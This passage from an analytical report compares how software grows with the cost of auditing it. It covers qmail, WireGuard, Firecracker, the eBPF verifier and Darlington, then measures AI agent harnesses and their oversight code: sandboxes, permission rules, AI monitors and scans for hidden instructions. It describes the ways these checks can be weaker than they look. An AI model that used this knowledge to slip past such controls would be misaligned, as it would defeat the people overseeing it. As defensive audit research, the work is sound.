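| Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues | Median lines per file | Rose until about 1998, then stayed level |

The totals rose every time, while the averages and ratios mostly fell or stayed level. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues point out that Lehman's law doesn't specify which kind of measure it means. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou divided by lines because a total would rise whenever programmers added code, and they concede that their ratio might miss changes in total complexity. Their ratio makes sense for checking whether code is getting worse, but an auditor also needs to know how much code there is.

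Dividing total complexity by the number of module pairs makes the ratio especially likely to fall as a program adds modules, because pairs increase much faster than modules. Vsftpd went from 23 modules to 38, which raised the number of possible pairs from 253 to 703. Its total complexity would have had to nearly triple to keep the ratio level, but its code only a little more than doubled.

The same researchers reached different conclusions about largely the same programs. In 2009, Xie and colleagues judged that the complexity law held for all seven programs they studied. They argued that programmers rarely did anything to reduce complexity, and that where a ratio fell, it was because the program had grown. Two years later, after adding two programs, they concluded that the evidence did not confirm the law for all of them. The 2009 paper also prints identical complexity figures for Samba and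 BIND, evidently a copying error, so its numbers are less trustworthy than its reasoning.

Lehman's law also allows for clean-up work, which makes it hard to refute. Israeli and Feitelson observe that rising complexity fits the law, and so does falling complexity if somebody worked to reduce it. They found such work in Linux, where one function that translated device requests had reached a cyclomatic complexity of almost 600. Programmers replaced its long list of cases with a lookup table, which cut the figure to 6. Critics of the measure would reply that the table needs about as much testing as the list did, and that the measure doesn't reflect this. Israeli and Feitelson think the table is easier to understand, which seems right, but an auditor would still have to check every entry.

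Deliberate clean-ups seem to be uncommon. In *Studying Software Evolution for Taming Software Complexity*, Suh and Neamtiu searched the histories of seven open-source programs for releases that reduced complexity. Describing their earlier work on this question, Neamtiu and colleagues say that such releases mostly resulted from large redesigns. But according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Two Studies of Software Evolution* (2021), Unix developers used modularity to restrain rising complexity over several decades, though this progress now appears to be slowing or even reversing.

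Averages can also hide the worst code. In Linux, the share of functions with a complexity above 10 fell from 15% to about 8%, and median complexity fell from 4 to 2. Over the same period, the number of functions with a complexity of 50 or more rose from 15 to 400. Israeli and Feitelson cite a classification in which code above 50 is "untestable". The most extreme functions usually handled hardware, and they typically took a numbered request and checked it against dozens of cases to select an action. A harness function that handles requests for every tool could easily take the same form, with another case for each new tool.

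### An average that falls while the audit doubles

Suppose a permission checker has 100 functions, each with 30 lines and a complexity of 6. Over two years its programmers add 200 simpler functions, each with 15 lines and a complexity of 3, and leave the old ones alone. The measures used in these studies then give very different pictures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,000 | 6,000 |
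| Total complexity | 600 | 1,200 |
| Average complexity per function | 6 | 4 |
| Complexity per line | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complexity per possible pair of functions | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The average function has become a third less complex, although nobody has simplified any existing code. This helps a programmer who has to change one of the new functions, but an auditor has to read all 300, with twice as many lines and twice as many independent paths as before. The number of possible pairs of functions has also risen from 4,950 to 44,850, which gives about nine times as many places where one function might interfere with another. Most of those pairs will never interact, but the auditor has to check that they don't.

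The total is therefore the right measure for an audit, as long as it counts only the code that needs auditing. If 150 of the new functions only format messages, and run in a separate process that can't affect any decision, the auditor can leave them out. The remaining code has 150 functions, 3,750 lines and a total complexity of 750, an increase of a quarter instead of a doubling. None of these studies measured the trusted computing base separately, so their totals may overstate how much audit work grew.

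### Which programs the studies chose

Neamtiu and colleagues studied only programs that had at least five years of releases, were fairly large and were still actively maintained. These criteria excluded small programs that their owners had finished and then left alone, even widely used ones, though such programs would be ideal for an auditor. The finding that all nine programs grew is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

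The choice of programs may also make complexity look better than it usually is. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou picked the large applications in their study after PHP developers had said they were important and showed signs of high quality. Projects that became too tangled to maintain are less likely to last long enough to be studied. Godfrey and Tu mention that the maintainers of the programming language Perl began a massive redesign because they felt its core had become almost unmaintainable.

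The growth measurements in these studies also end by 2014, before AI models wrote much code. In the older projects, the number of available programmers seems to have limited growth more than complexity did. For most of its history, glibc had six or fewer people making changes and grew at a steady rate, whereas Linux kept recruiting contributors and its growth accelerated. A company whose AI agents write code can add to a program much faster without hiring anyone, so harnesses will probably grow faster than these older programs did.

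Finally, the researchers did not look for programs whose owners had set a limit on size. Most of the growth they measured was in projects whose maintainers welcomed new features and, in the case of Linux, support for new hardware from anyone willing to write it. A program whose owner turns down such additions might grow very differently.

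## Programs that were kept small, and safety checkers that grew

Some programmers have tried to keep their programs small to make them more secure. Three of these programs became very widely used: qmail, which delivers email, WireGuard, which encrypts network traffic, and Firecracker, which runs code for Amazon's customers in virtual machines. Two other programs are closer in purpose to oversight software because they are meant to stop something else from doing damage. One, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, almost tripled in size in five years. The other, the shutdown software at Canada's Darlington nuclear station, was short but still very expensive to approve.

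### A mail server that borrowed from the operating system

In 1995 Sendmail was by far the most popular program for passing email between servers, and people kept finding security holes in it. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) looks back on writing qmail to replace Sendmail. He complained at the time that any minor bug in Sendmail's 41,000 lines of code was a major security risk.

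In his own comparison of the two programs, he counted words instead of lines. He treated each name, number and punctuation mark in the code as one word and left out comments.

| | qmail | Sendmail |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | 74,745 | 178,375 |
| Early 1997 | 117,685 | 209,955 |
| Mid-1998 | 124,540 | 232,188 |

Qmail grew fast while it was unfinished, but by only 6% in the sixteen months between versions 1.00 and 1.03. Sendmail grew by 11% over nearly the same period. Qmail 1.03 was still the current release when Bernstein wrote in 2007, and a slightly modified version from its users had added only 371 words.

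Qmail was a little over half the size of Sendmail, probably somewhat under 30,000 lines, judging by Sendmail's ratio of words to lines. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds. Having half as much code can't explain all of that difference. Bernstein also credits his low error rate, which he had spent years reducing by noticing which programming habits led to mistakes and giving them up.

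Much of qmail's saving in code came from using what Unix already provided. For example, a user can leave a file of instructions for forwarding mail. Sendmail used its own code to check whether that user was allowed to read the file, and then to track whose instructions it was following. This code was considerable and had quite a few bugs. Qmail starts a small delivery program under the user's own account, so the operating system's ordinary permission checks apply. Sendmail also needed code to read the file where it looked up mailing lists, because the file had its own format. Qmail keeps each list's instructions in a file named after the list, so it finds them by opening that file.

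qmail's design eliminated some of the complexity. The operating system already had permission checks and a way to find files by name, and qmail's users already depended on both, so the computer as a whole had less code. The design required one extra process for each delivery, which Bernstein considered trivial.

In 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, his mail server, and ten years later nobody had claimed it. The offer excluded attacks that only make the server unavailable, bugs in the operating system, and unencrypted network traffic. He also mentioned a counter that could overflow, found by the security researcher Georgi Guninski, but said the standard configuration limited memory too tightly for this to happen. An assumption of this kind failed in 2020, when the security company Qualys published a remote attack on qmail that used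 an overflow Guninski had reported in 2005. The attack worked because common installations limited the memory of the program that receives mail but not of the one that delivers it. An auditor who read only qmail's code could not have known which limits an installation would set.

Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objects that comparing qmail only with Sendmail ignores Postfix, Exim and Courier, newer mail servers that would undermine the argument. The objection is fair, because two programs by different people differ in much more than size, and Sendmail was unusually easy to improve on.

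### A network tunnel that does one job

WireGuard is virtual private network software, which creates encrypted connections between computers. Its author promised from the start that people could check it. In *WireGuard*, Donenfeld (2017) put the Linux version at under 4,000 lines, "making it easily audited and verified". Slides from Donenfeld (2018) give 3,771 lines, compared with 116,730 for OpenVPN and 405,894 for StrongSwan, two established alternatives.

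These counts leave out code that the programs need. The OpenVPN count excludes OpenSSL, the library that does its encryption. Voss points out in a blog post that the WireGuard count excludes the basic cryptographic functions, the command-line tools and the versions for other operating systems. The gap is still much too large for these omissions alone to explain.

WireGuard stayed small mostly by leaving out features. The official slides, WireGuard (2018), call the design "opinionated" and stress that it handles only layer 3, the level at which computers exchange internet packets. It also uses one fixed set of encryption methods. Many older systems let the two ends negotiate a method, which requires code for every option and for the negotiation itself, and an attacker can sometimes steer the negotiation towards a weak choice. If someone breaks one of WireGuard's methods, the developers replace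 it rather than add an option, and everybody has to install the new version.

Some of the complexity moved to the people who run networks. WireGuard identifies each computer by its public key, as the remote login program SSH does, and administrators have to distribute the keys. A company that wants employees to log in with a password and receive a network address automatically needs additional software. That software can't break WireGuard's encryption, but if it gives an attacker a valid key, WireGuard will let the attacker in. An audit of the company's whole network would therefore have to include it.

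*WireGuard* (2018), a November talk abstract from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes the program as nearly ready to join the Linux kernel after three years of development, with a formally proven cryptographic protocol. The proof covers the messages that the computers exchange, but a programmer can still implement a sound protocol badly, so the length of the code matters too. Linus Torvalds, quoted by Voss, called WireGuard "a work of art" after admitting that he had only skimmed it. Skimming is far less thorough than an audit, but few people would try even that with StrongSwan.

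A short specification also makes a program easier to replace. Voss notes that another team wrote the FreeBSD version from the specification instead of adapting the Linux code. If one implementation becomes too large or too buggy, its users can switch to another without changing anything on the computers at the other end.

### A virtual machine monitor that regained its missing features

A virtual machine needs an outside program, called a virtual machine monitor, to set it up, manage its memory and imitate devices such as a disk and a network card. Unlike an AI monitor, this program does not judge behaviour. It has to withstand attack, because hostile code inside the virtual machine can send it any input. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* puts the Firecracker monitor at about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU, the usual choice on Linux, at over 1.4 million.

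Amazon's engineers made Firecracker small largely by deleting code from crosvm, an existing virtual machine monitor. They removed more than half of it, according to their slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). They left out the BIOS, which starts up an ordinary PC, and PCI, the standard way for an operating system to find and use devices. They could do without these because they were building for one purpose, running many customers' short programs on shared machines. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software was handling trillions of requests a month by 2020.

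Most of the complexity that customers need is in the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine. *Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025) explains that the security boundary is a small set of emulated devices, so the guest can have every feature of Linux without giving an attacker more to target outside the virtual machine. A flaw in the guest's kernel harms only the customer using that guest.

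The rest of the complexity is in the host, the operating system that Firecracker runs on. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) ran the same four kinds of task (computation, networking, memory use and writing files) on four setups and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines each setup executed. They also counted how many of the kernel's roughly 350 system calls each setup could make.

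| Setup | Host kernel lines executed | System calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | 63,163 | No special limit |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 36 |
| Linux containers | 90,595 | All except 44 |
| gVisor, Google's sandbox | 91,161 | 53, or 68 with host networking |

Firecracker used 23% more of the host kernel's code than an ordinary process with no isolation, and the kernel code it used was longer than Firecracker itself. So someone who audits only Firecracker's 50,000 lines has read less than half of the code that isolates one customer from another in normal use. But an attacker who took over Firecracker would find it hard to reach the rest of the kernel, because Firecracker is allowed to make only a short list of system calls. For comparison, QEMU with the kernel's virtualization support needs up to 270 different calls, according to a web summary of Amazon's paper *Firecracker*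 (2020).

Firecracker has since regained some of the features its designers left out. Optional PCI support returned in 2025, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.13.0*. That December, NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.0* listed new kinds of device and a way to add memory while a virtual machine is running. By June 2026, NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.16.0* included a preview of adding and removing PCI devices while a virtual machine is running. The notes don't include line counts, but the additions clearly point toward a larger program.

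The PCI code soon proved to have a serious flaw. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) warned that someone with full control of a guest could change a device's settings after the device had started, and so write outside the memory set aside for it. This could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might let the attacker run code on the host. Anthropic had reported the problem. According to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.4*, the fix made the PCI code enforce the same start-up sequence as the older device code. The same release fixed a fault in the new memory feature that could leave a guest with access to memory Firecracker had already taken back.

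Amazon limited the damage by leaving PCI off by default, and AWS reports that none of its own services were affected. Users may have wanted PCI for speed, since turning it off can slow disks and networks, according to the bulletin. Leaving a feature off by default protects people who don't need it, but an auditor approving the program for everyone still has to read its code.

### A safety checker with users who want a yes

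eBPF is a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, where they can filter network traffic or record what other software does. Many security products depend on it. Because a faulty program in the kernel could corrupt the whole machine, the kernel first passes each one to the verifier, which decides whether it is safe to run. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a control on an AI agent, which also has to judge unfamiliar requests before they take effect.

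*SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs that are too long, contain unreachable instructions, or might loop forever. The second simulates the program one instruction at a time, tracking what each value could be, to make sure the program never touches memory it shouldn't.

A checker like this has to reject some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up between 0 and 800 bytes, and the program limits the second to whatever space remains, so the two can't overflow. But the verifier stores a separate range for each number. The second record's start and length can each be anywhere from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. To accept it, the verifier would have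 to track how the start and length are related, which takes more code and more time.

Whenever the verifier rejects a safe program, users have a reason to ask for a more sophisticated one, and every new eBPF feature adds to what it must check. Lim and Han count 5,245 lines in March 2019 and 15,274 in May 2024, an increase of about 160 lines a month. Formal methods have not kept up, and existing proofs cover only parts of the verifier. The verifier also has no formal specification for auditors to check it against, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had published a complete description of eBPF's design and implementation in the nine years since its release.

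eBPF's security record is poor. *Code-Survey* (2024), which used a language model to analyse eBPF's development history, lists 425 bugs for the verifier's main file, three times as many as for any other eBPF file. The number of verifier bugs also rose and fell with changes to the instructions the verifier has to handle. Lim and Han classify 28 of 41 publicly catalogued eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023 as memory errors. In one of them, from 2021, the verifier miscalculated the possible range of a 32-bit number, which an ordinary user could exploit to take over the machine.

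Most Linux distributions responded by barring ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. The verifier still runs, but it now mainly catches mistakes by people who already have extensive power over the machine. Lim and Han add that people who need eBPF in a restricted environment often get around the ban by running a more privileged process, which weakens security in another way. Audits continue, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, reports that independent reviewers are still confirming new findings.

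Even with a verifier of 15,000 lines, users still have to do a lot of the work. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) collects cases in which developers rewrote correct code because the verifier couldn't analyze it. The networking project Cilium had combined two similar code paths to avoid repetition, and had to separate them again. Verifier bugs also differ between kernel versions, so developers sometimes have to write a program that avoids all of them. Some of the complexity of checking has therefore spread into thousands of other programs, making them harder to read.

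Two newer designs try to rely less on the verifier. Lim and Han's design runs every eBPF program in a sandbox that confines its memory accesses, with a slowdown of up to 4%. The verifier could then get a range wrong without exposing the rest of the kernel, but it still has to do other kinds of checks.

The other design, the eBPF Certificate Framework, uses the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. When the verifier can't determine whether a step is safe, it outputs the exact condition that must hold for the step to be safe. Software outside the kernel then searches for a proof, and a small checker inside the kernel checks that proof line by line. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps. The search program can be enormous and full of bugs, because a wrong proof should fail the check.

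The checker for this framework has about 5,000 lines of C, roughly the size of the whole verifier in 2019. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. In some places it accepted a step of the proof without checking it, and the researchers could forge proofs that would get unsafe programs into the kernel. The checker was short enough to audit, but these bugs went undetected until the researchers tried to describe it precisely enough to prove it correct.

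Their replacement, Keel, is a checker that has been proved correct and accepts the same proofs. It stores its algebraic rules in a table, so programmers can add a rule, with its own proof, without changing the checker. The verifier still has to be trusted because it writes the statement that each proof must establish. This arrangement makes the trusted code smaller only if the verifier's owners stop extending the verifier.

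### The shutdown computers at Darlington

Each reactor at the Darlington station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems. One stops the reaction by dropping rods into the reactor, and the other by injecting a liquid. In earlier Canadian stations, hardware such as relays made most of the decisions about when to shut down. At Darlington, the owner, Ontario Hydro, gave the job to software that ran separately from the computers controlling the plant. Different teams wrote the programs for the two systems. The programs' task was simple to describe. They compared sensor readings with fixed limits and shut down the reactor if a reading crossed one.

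In the late 1980s Canada's nuclear regulator decided that ordinary review was not enough to show that these programs were correct. With advice from the software engineer David Parnas, the parties agreed on a much stricter procedure. One group wrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. Another group worked from the code alone and wrote tables of what it did. A third group compared the two sets of tables. The work was slow and tedious, and the delay to the station's licence was costly for Ontario Hydro.

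The regulator eventually let the station operate, on condition that its owner redesign the software. The code had passed review, but its structure was so awkward that even a modest change could have meant repeating much of that work. In the 1990s engineers rebuilt it in modules, each containing one decision that was likely to change, so that a later change would affect only a small part of the code and its tables.

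The Darlington case shows that a small program can be expensive to audit. The programs were short and had a fixed job, and nobody was asking for new features. Audits were expensive because the programmers had not written the code with an audit in mind and the regulator insisted on strong evidence. An owner who wants repeated audits has to plan for them while writing the first version.

### Splitting code by privilege

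Qmail consists of several programs that run under separate accounts. Its original documentation presented this as a strength, since an attacker who took over five of them still couldn't take over the machine. Bernstein later decided that the division had not helped at all. One of the programs sends outgoing mail, so an attacker who controlled it could read and alter everybody's messages, which would be a disaster for users even if the attacker couldn't take over the machine.

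He argues that giving a program fewer permissions is different from making it untrusted. A program is untrusted only if nothing it does can violate the users' security requirements. His example is a converter that turns a compressed photograph into a plain image. Suppose the operating system lets it read that one file, write that one image and do nothing else. An attacker who takes control of the converter with a malicious photograph can choose which picture appears, but could have done that anyway by sending a different photograph, so an auditor can leave the converter out of the audit.

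The gains from this can be large. Suppose a program has 20,000 lines and one bug in every 1,000 lines, or about 20 bugs. If its owner halves both the bug rate and the amount of code, about 5 remain. If the owner can then confine four-fifths of the remaining code in this way, about one bug is left in code that matters for security. Each improvement makes the others easier, because a team can spend much more time on each line when there are only 2,000 of them.

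The method stops working when one program has to handle data from several sources. The operating system can keep a mail reader away from other programs' files, but it can't stop one message inside the mail reader from corrupting another. In an AI agent, a component that converts one web page to text could be untrusted in this strict sense, but the agent's main loop could not, because it has to combine the user's instructions with web pages and private files to be useful.

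Bernstein goes too far in dismissing limits on damage. A limit that leaves a security hole open can still reduce the loss from a whole machine to some mail, and companies reasonably pay for that. But each extra layer also adds code. Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, sets up restrictions on Firecracker as a second line of defence in case an attacker escapes from the virtual machine. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could allow files on the host to be overwritten through a symbolic link.

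### Freezing a program or throwing it away

Freezing a program keeps its audit valid, and qmail shows that this can work for a long time. Internet mail standards changed slowly enough for a program from 1998 to stay useful, and users who wanted more features could patch it or put other software around it. Those additions needed their own audit. A frozen program also keeps its flaws. The overflow that Guninski reported in 2005 was still in qmail when Qualys exploited it fifteen years later.

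Owners can also avoid growth by discarding a running copy of a program instead of adding code to maintain it. Brooker compares two of Amazon's database services. Linux tends to fill free memory with data it might need later, which is wasteful when many virtual machines share a computer. In the older service, an extra process tracks every page of memory and clears out unused ones. In the newer one, Amazon shuts down each virtual machine after a fixed time and starts another, which makes the memory-tracking code unnecessary. This is possible only because connections, caching and the coordination of transactions happen elsewhere, so some of the complexity moved there.

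To save time, Amazon starts many of these virtual machines from one saved copy. Identical copies might produce identical "random" numbers, which would break any encryption that depends on them. Preventing this takes additional code.

Replacing a whole program takes more work than repairing it, but it can correct decisions that nobody could fix piece by piece. Bernstein replaced Sendmail, Amazon replaced QEMU for one purpose, and Ontario Hydro replaced its own shutdown software. In all three cases the new program had a narrower job or a clearer specification than the old one, or its developers knew much more about what an auditor would need. A rewrite without any of those advantages would probably grow as the old program did.

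### What a few successes can establish

Qmail and WireGuard show that a few people can write a small program that does a demanding job for a very large number of users. The seL4 kernel, which researchers proved correct, is another well-known example. We can't tell from these examples how often such attempts succeed, because programmers who set out to write something small have little reason to publish a retrospective if the program grew or if nobody wanted it without more features.

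Most of the favourable evidence also comes from the people who wrote the programs. The makers of qmail, WireGuard and Firecracker supplied the size figures and chose which rivals to compare their programs with. The programmers' skill is also hard to separate from their method. Bernstein had spent years reducing his rate of errors, and nobody could require him to add features. A company with a sales department and forty engineers might follow the same rules and get a different result.

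The eBPF verifier comes closest to a recorded failure. In 2019 it was about as long as the certificate checker is now, and a few people could have read all of it. It became unmanageable through a series of reasonable additions. Each let the kernel accept more safe programs or support a feature people wanted, and no single addition was the obvious place to stop. Firecracker's recent releases look like a milder case, with the important difference that its owner left the riskiest addition switched off.

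### How an AI monitor's task compares

Firecracker already confines AI agents. Brooker describes an Amazon service that gives each agent session its own virtual machine for up to eight hours, then destroys the machine. The design doesn't depend on which model is running or what the agent is trying to do, so Amazon has no reason to add code for a new model. WireGuard similarly encrypts packets regardless of what they are for.

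A monitor that judges an agent's intentions has to keep changing. Qmail could stay the same after 1998 because the format of email did, but a monitor last updated even a year ago would have no information about the tools that agents use today. Darlington's software read a fixed set of sensors and had tables for every case, but nobody can write an equivalent table for "goes beyond what the user asked for".

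The comparison with the eBPF verifier is even less encouraging. The verifier checks programs in a precisely defined instruction set, mostly to answer one technical question about memory, and it still tripled in size. An AI monitor has to answer a much vaguer question about shell commands, emails and any tools a company connects later. Its users, like the verifier's, will notice false refusals and ask for exceptions. If the monitor contains a model, many of those exceptions will end up in the model's prompt.

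A small checker may still suit part of the job. In the certificate framework, the side that wants permission must produce the proof, and the kernel only has to check it. An agent could likewise be required to supply a proof that its script writes only inside one folder, and the checker would not need to grow as agents became more capable or their scripts more complicated. But the agent cannot prove that the user wanted the files in that folder overwritten.

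## How large AI agent harnesses are and how fast they change

Barbaste and colleagues measured eleven harnesses in July 2026 and compared eight of them with copies saved in April. In the same month, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues reported how often five harnesses release new versions and tested how 35 releases of one harness affected its agent's work (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026). Together, the two studies show fairly well how big harnesses are and how quickly they change, but much less well how much of the code is for oversight.

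### From 5,000 lines to over a million

| Harness | Approximate lines, July 2026 | How it isolates the agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 | Optional, through outside tools such as Docker |
| Aider | 20,000–40,000 | Not at all |
| Mistral Vibe | 63,000 | Not at all |
| Pi | 80,000–110,000 | Not at all, by design |
| OpenHands | 80,000–110,000 | Containers or remote machines |
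| Claude Code | Over 500,000 | Optional operating-system sandbox |
| OpenClaw | Over 500,000 | Not at all |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | Not at all |
| Gemini CLI | Over 600,000 | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Hermes | 642,000 | Only through outside containers or machines |
| Codex | 1,120,000 | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows |

All of these do much the same work except OpenClaw, which passes coding jobs to other agents. Yet Codex has over 200 times as many lines of code as mini-SWE-agent.

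The counts are rough, and Barbaste and colleagues warn that lines in Python, TypeScript and Rust aren't directly comparable. They also put Mistral Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, at 20,000 to 40,000 lines in one place and 63,000 in another. The Claude Code figure is the hardest to check because it comes from a copy of the source code that circulated publicly in March 2026, and the product had changed considerably by July. Anyone can recount the other ten harnesses from their public code.

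An agent can fix bugs with far fewer than a million lines of code. Mini-SWE-agent's core of about 100 lines gives the model one tool, the shell, and keeps sending it the whole conversation until it finishes. In spring 2026 its developers reported that it solved at least 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests, while OpenAI reported 69.1% for Codex. These results show that most of Codex's code must be there for reasons other than fixing bugs, but not that the smaller harness is better, because the two ran different models.

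Some of those reasons concern safety. By default, mini-SWE-agent's only safety measures are limits on things like the agent's steps and spending. Barbaste and colleagues also print a working harness of about 90 lines as a starting point for programmers. It runs any shell command the model writes, with no permission check or sandbox. A harness this small can still be safe if something outside it confines the agent, as the virtual machine did in the first version of Claude Cowork. An auditor would then have to examine whatever confines the agent.

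### What Codex gained in one quarter

Codex had about 621,000 lines in April and 1.12 million in July, an increase of 80%. It grew by roughly 5,500 lines a day, about five times as fast as the Linux kernel was growing in 2000. At least 45% of the July version would have been new to someone who had read all of Codex in April. The real share would be higher, because net growth doesn't count replaced lines.

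The main additions were memory that lasts between sessions, a marketplace for plugins, live voice, a way for the model to call tools by writing code, and Guardian, Codex's AI reviewer. Only Guardian is oversight software. Plugins, voice and the connections between Codex and other programs total at least 100,000 lines of code.

Much of the pressure to grow seems to come from rivals. Codex's developers copied the names of Claude Code's hooks exactly and added a tool that imports Claude Code's saved sessions and settings. Over the same three months, the number of harnesses that save copies of a project's files so that users can undo an agent's changes rose from one to three. When rivals copy a feature within weeks, users will probably expect more features, and expect them sooner, which strengthens the pressure behind Lehman's growth law.

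Mistral Vibe also grew quickly, from 35,600 lines to 63,000. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, received only 18 commits (saved sets of changes) in the period because its development had mostly stopped. Even mini-SWE-agent gained a time limit and a rule that stops it after repeated badly formed replies. None of these changes is unreasonable, and an auditor would want changes like the time limit and the stopping rule.

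Codex's 80% growth is for one product in one quarter, and it may not continue at that rate. It fits the expectation that harnesses would grow faster than older programs did.

### How much of the code is oversight software

Neither study gives the percentage of code that serves oversight. Liu and colleagues cite a community estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code is "AI decision logic" and 98.4% is operational infrastructure. That infrastructure includes the permission checks, but also the code that shortens long conversations, stores sessions, loads plugins and coordinates sub-agents, so the 98.4% is not the share that serves oversight.

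The sizes of individual parts are more useful. In Hermes, the module that decides which commands need approval has about 3,200 lines, or 0.5% of the harness. It first applies the user's own bans, then checks the command against twelve patterns for disastrous commands, such as erasing the whole disk. Those disastrous commands stay blocked even if the user has turned approvals off. Next, the module undoes common tricks for disguising commands and compares the result with 47 patterns for dangerous ones. A separate program scans the content, and the user can add an AI model that approves, denies or escalates.

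At 3,200 lines, this module is shorter than WireGuard, and a few people could read it. They would also have to find out when it runs, because Hermes skips the check for dangerous commands when the agent works inside a container, unless the container has access to a folder on the host. Separate code outside the module scans project instructions, saved memories and newly installed skills for hidden instructions to the model, so 0.5% is a minimum for the share of Hermes that serves oversight. The trusted computing base may be far bigger, because other code running in the same process could interfere with the check.

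Built-in sandboxes are among the features that require the most code, at several thousand lines each, according to Barbaste and colleagues. If Codex's sandbox has fewer than 10,000 lines, it makes up less than 1% of the harness. Sandboxes need this much code partly because they support three operating systems, each with its own way of restricting a program. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, supports the same three with less code because it relies more on programs that the operating system already provides, much as qmail relied on Unix's permission checks.

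Companies that combine several harnesses may end up with duplicate isolation code. Omnigent, a program from the data company Databricks, lets one agent hand work to others that run in rival harnesses. It has about a million lines, of which 312,000 are production Python, and includes its own sandbox, network proxy and permission rules. Claude Code runs inside Omnigent's sandbox, but Codex uses its own. An auditor would therefore have to work out which sandbox applies to which agent.

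#### Large harnesses without a sandbox

A large harness may have very little code for confining its agent. Hermes and OpenCode have about 600,000 lines each and no operating-system sandbox of their own. When Barbaste and colleagues added them to the sample in July, they dropped their earlier inference that size and sandboxing go together. They had drawn it in April, when the two largest harnesses in the sample, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems.

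OpenCode relies on permission rules, which by default allow nearly everything inside the project folder. When a command needs approval, OpenCode tries to limit what the user's answer covers. It splits the command into words and looks up in a table how many of them identify the action. For `git` the number is two, so a user who chooses "always allow" for `git commit` permits later `git commit` commands but not `git push`. If the table listed one for `git`, the same answer would permit every `git` command, including ones that delete work or send it elsewhere.

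The table has about 130 entries and, according to a note in the code, was generated by a language model. Someone could check all of it in an afternoon, and should, because a single wrong digit could widen a permission without changing the program's length. OpenCode also contains a second, newer permission system that denies by default. An auditor has to read both systems until the developers remove one.

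Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and they let users add isolation as an extension. Their example permission check for risky commands is about 80 lines long. Leaving out the sandbox keeps the core small, and the argument against a partial one is reasonable. But anyone who installs Pi without adding anything has an agent that can do whatever the user can do.

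#### What an auditor could leave out

About three-fifths of OpenCode is interface code and developer kit, which connect to a central server that runs the agent. An auditor could skip most of this code, but not the part that shows the user what the agent wants to do and sends back the user's answer. A fault there could display the wrong command or report an approval the user never gave.

Codex consists of 126 Rust packages, up from 89 in April, and one of them is devoted to sandboxing. An auditor who wanted to ignore the packages for voice and plugins would first have to show that they can't weaken the sandbox, and somebody would have to repeat that work as the packages change.

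The oversight parts of harnesses, which an auditor can't ignore, are growing too. In April, Barbaste and colleagues described two safety mechanisms in Codex, its command rules and its sandbox. By July, Codex had added two more, hooks and Guardian. OpenHands dropped one program for assessing risky actions but added two that use fixed rules and another that combines the verdicts and keeps the most cautious. In Gemini CLI, most of the work between the two snapshots went into stricter permission rules and safer installation of add-ons.

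Both studies cover harnesses that developers install on their own machines. Neither measured the internal monitors that AI companies run over their own agents, and the size of a commercial coding agent is a poor predictor of the size of such a monitor.

### Rules that move out of the prompt

Barbaste and colleagues also noticed that companies were moving rules about agent behaviour from the prompt, where the model may not follow them, to configuration, where the harness can enforce them. The newest Codex prompts omit earlier instructions not to commit code or add unrequested extras. Settings that switch features on and off have replaced those instructions.

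This would be an improvement for an auditor, but the evidence for a general trend is weaker than it seems. Mistral deleted its "Never Commit" rule and rewrote the prompt around seven levels of priority, which the model still has to interpret. OpenHands now teaches its model how to commit. Both companies seem to have relaxed or rewritten a rule rather than enforced it more firmly.

Codex's command rules are an example of well-designed configuration. Each rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these examples when it loads the file. For instance, a rule that allows `git status` can list `git push` as a command it must not match. If someone later edits the rule so that it also matches `git push`, the test fails the next time Codex loads the file. An auditor can also read the examples to learn what the rule's author intended.

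An auditor can't tell which Codex settings apply on a machine by reading any one file. Codex combines settings from the employer's device management, the computer itself, a cloud service, the user, the project and the current session, and a separate component can block the lower levels from changing some of them.

Servers now also supply some of what used to be built into the harness. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts and some of its tools for each new model without releasing a new version of the harness. Mistral tests alternative prompts on different users, so two people with the same version may have agents with different instructions. An audit of one version of such a harness therefore covers the code and perhaps one of its prompts.

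### How often new versions appear

Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared five open-source harnesses with two older developer tools from March 2025 to February 2026. The older tools are VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and GitHub CLI, a command-line tool for the code-hosting site GitHub. The table gives the median review time for a proposed change.

| Program | Releases per week | Commits per day | Commits per release | Review time |
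|---|---|---|---|---|
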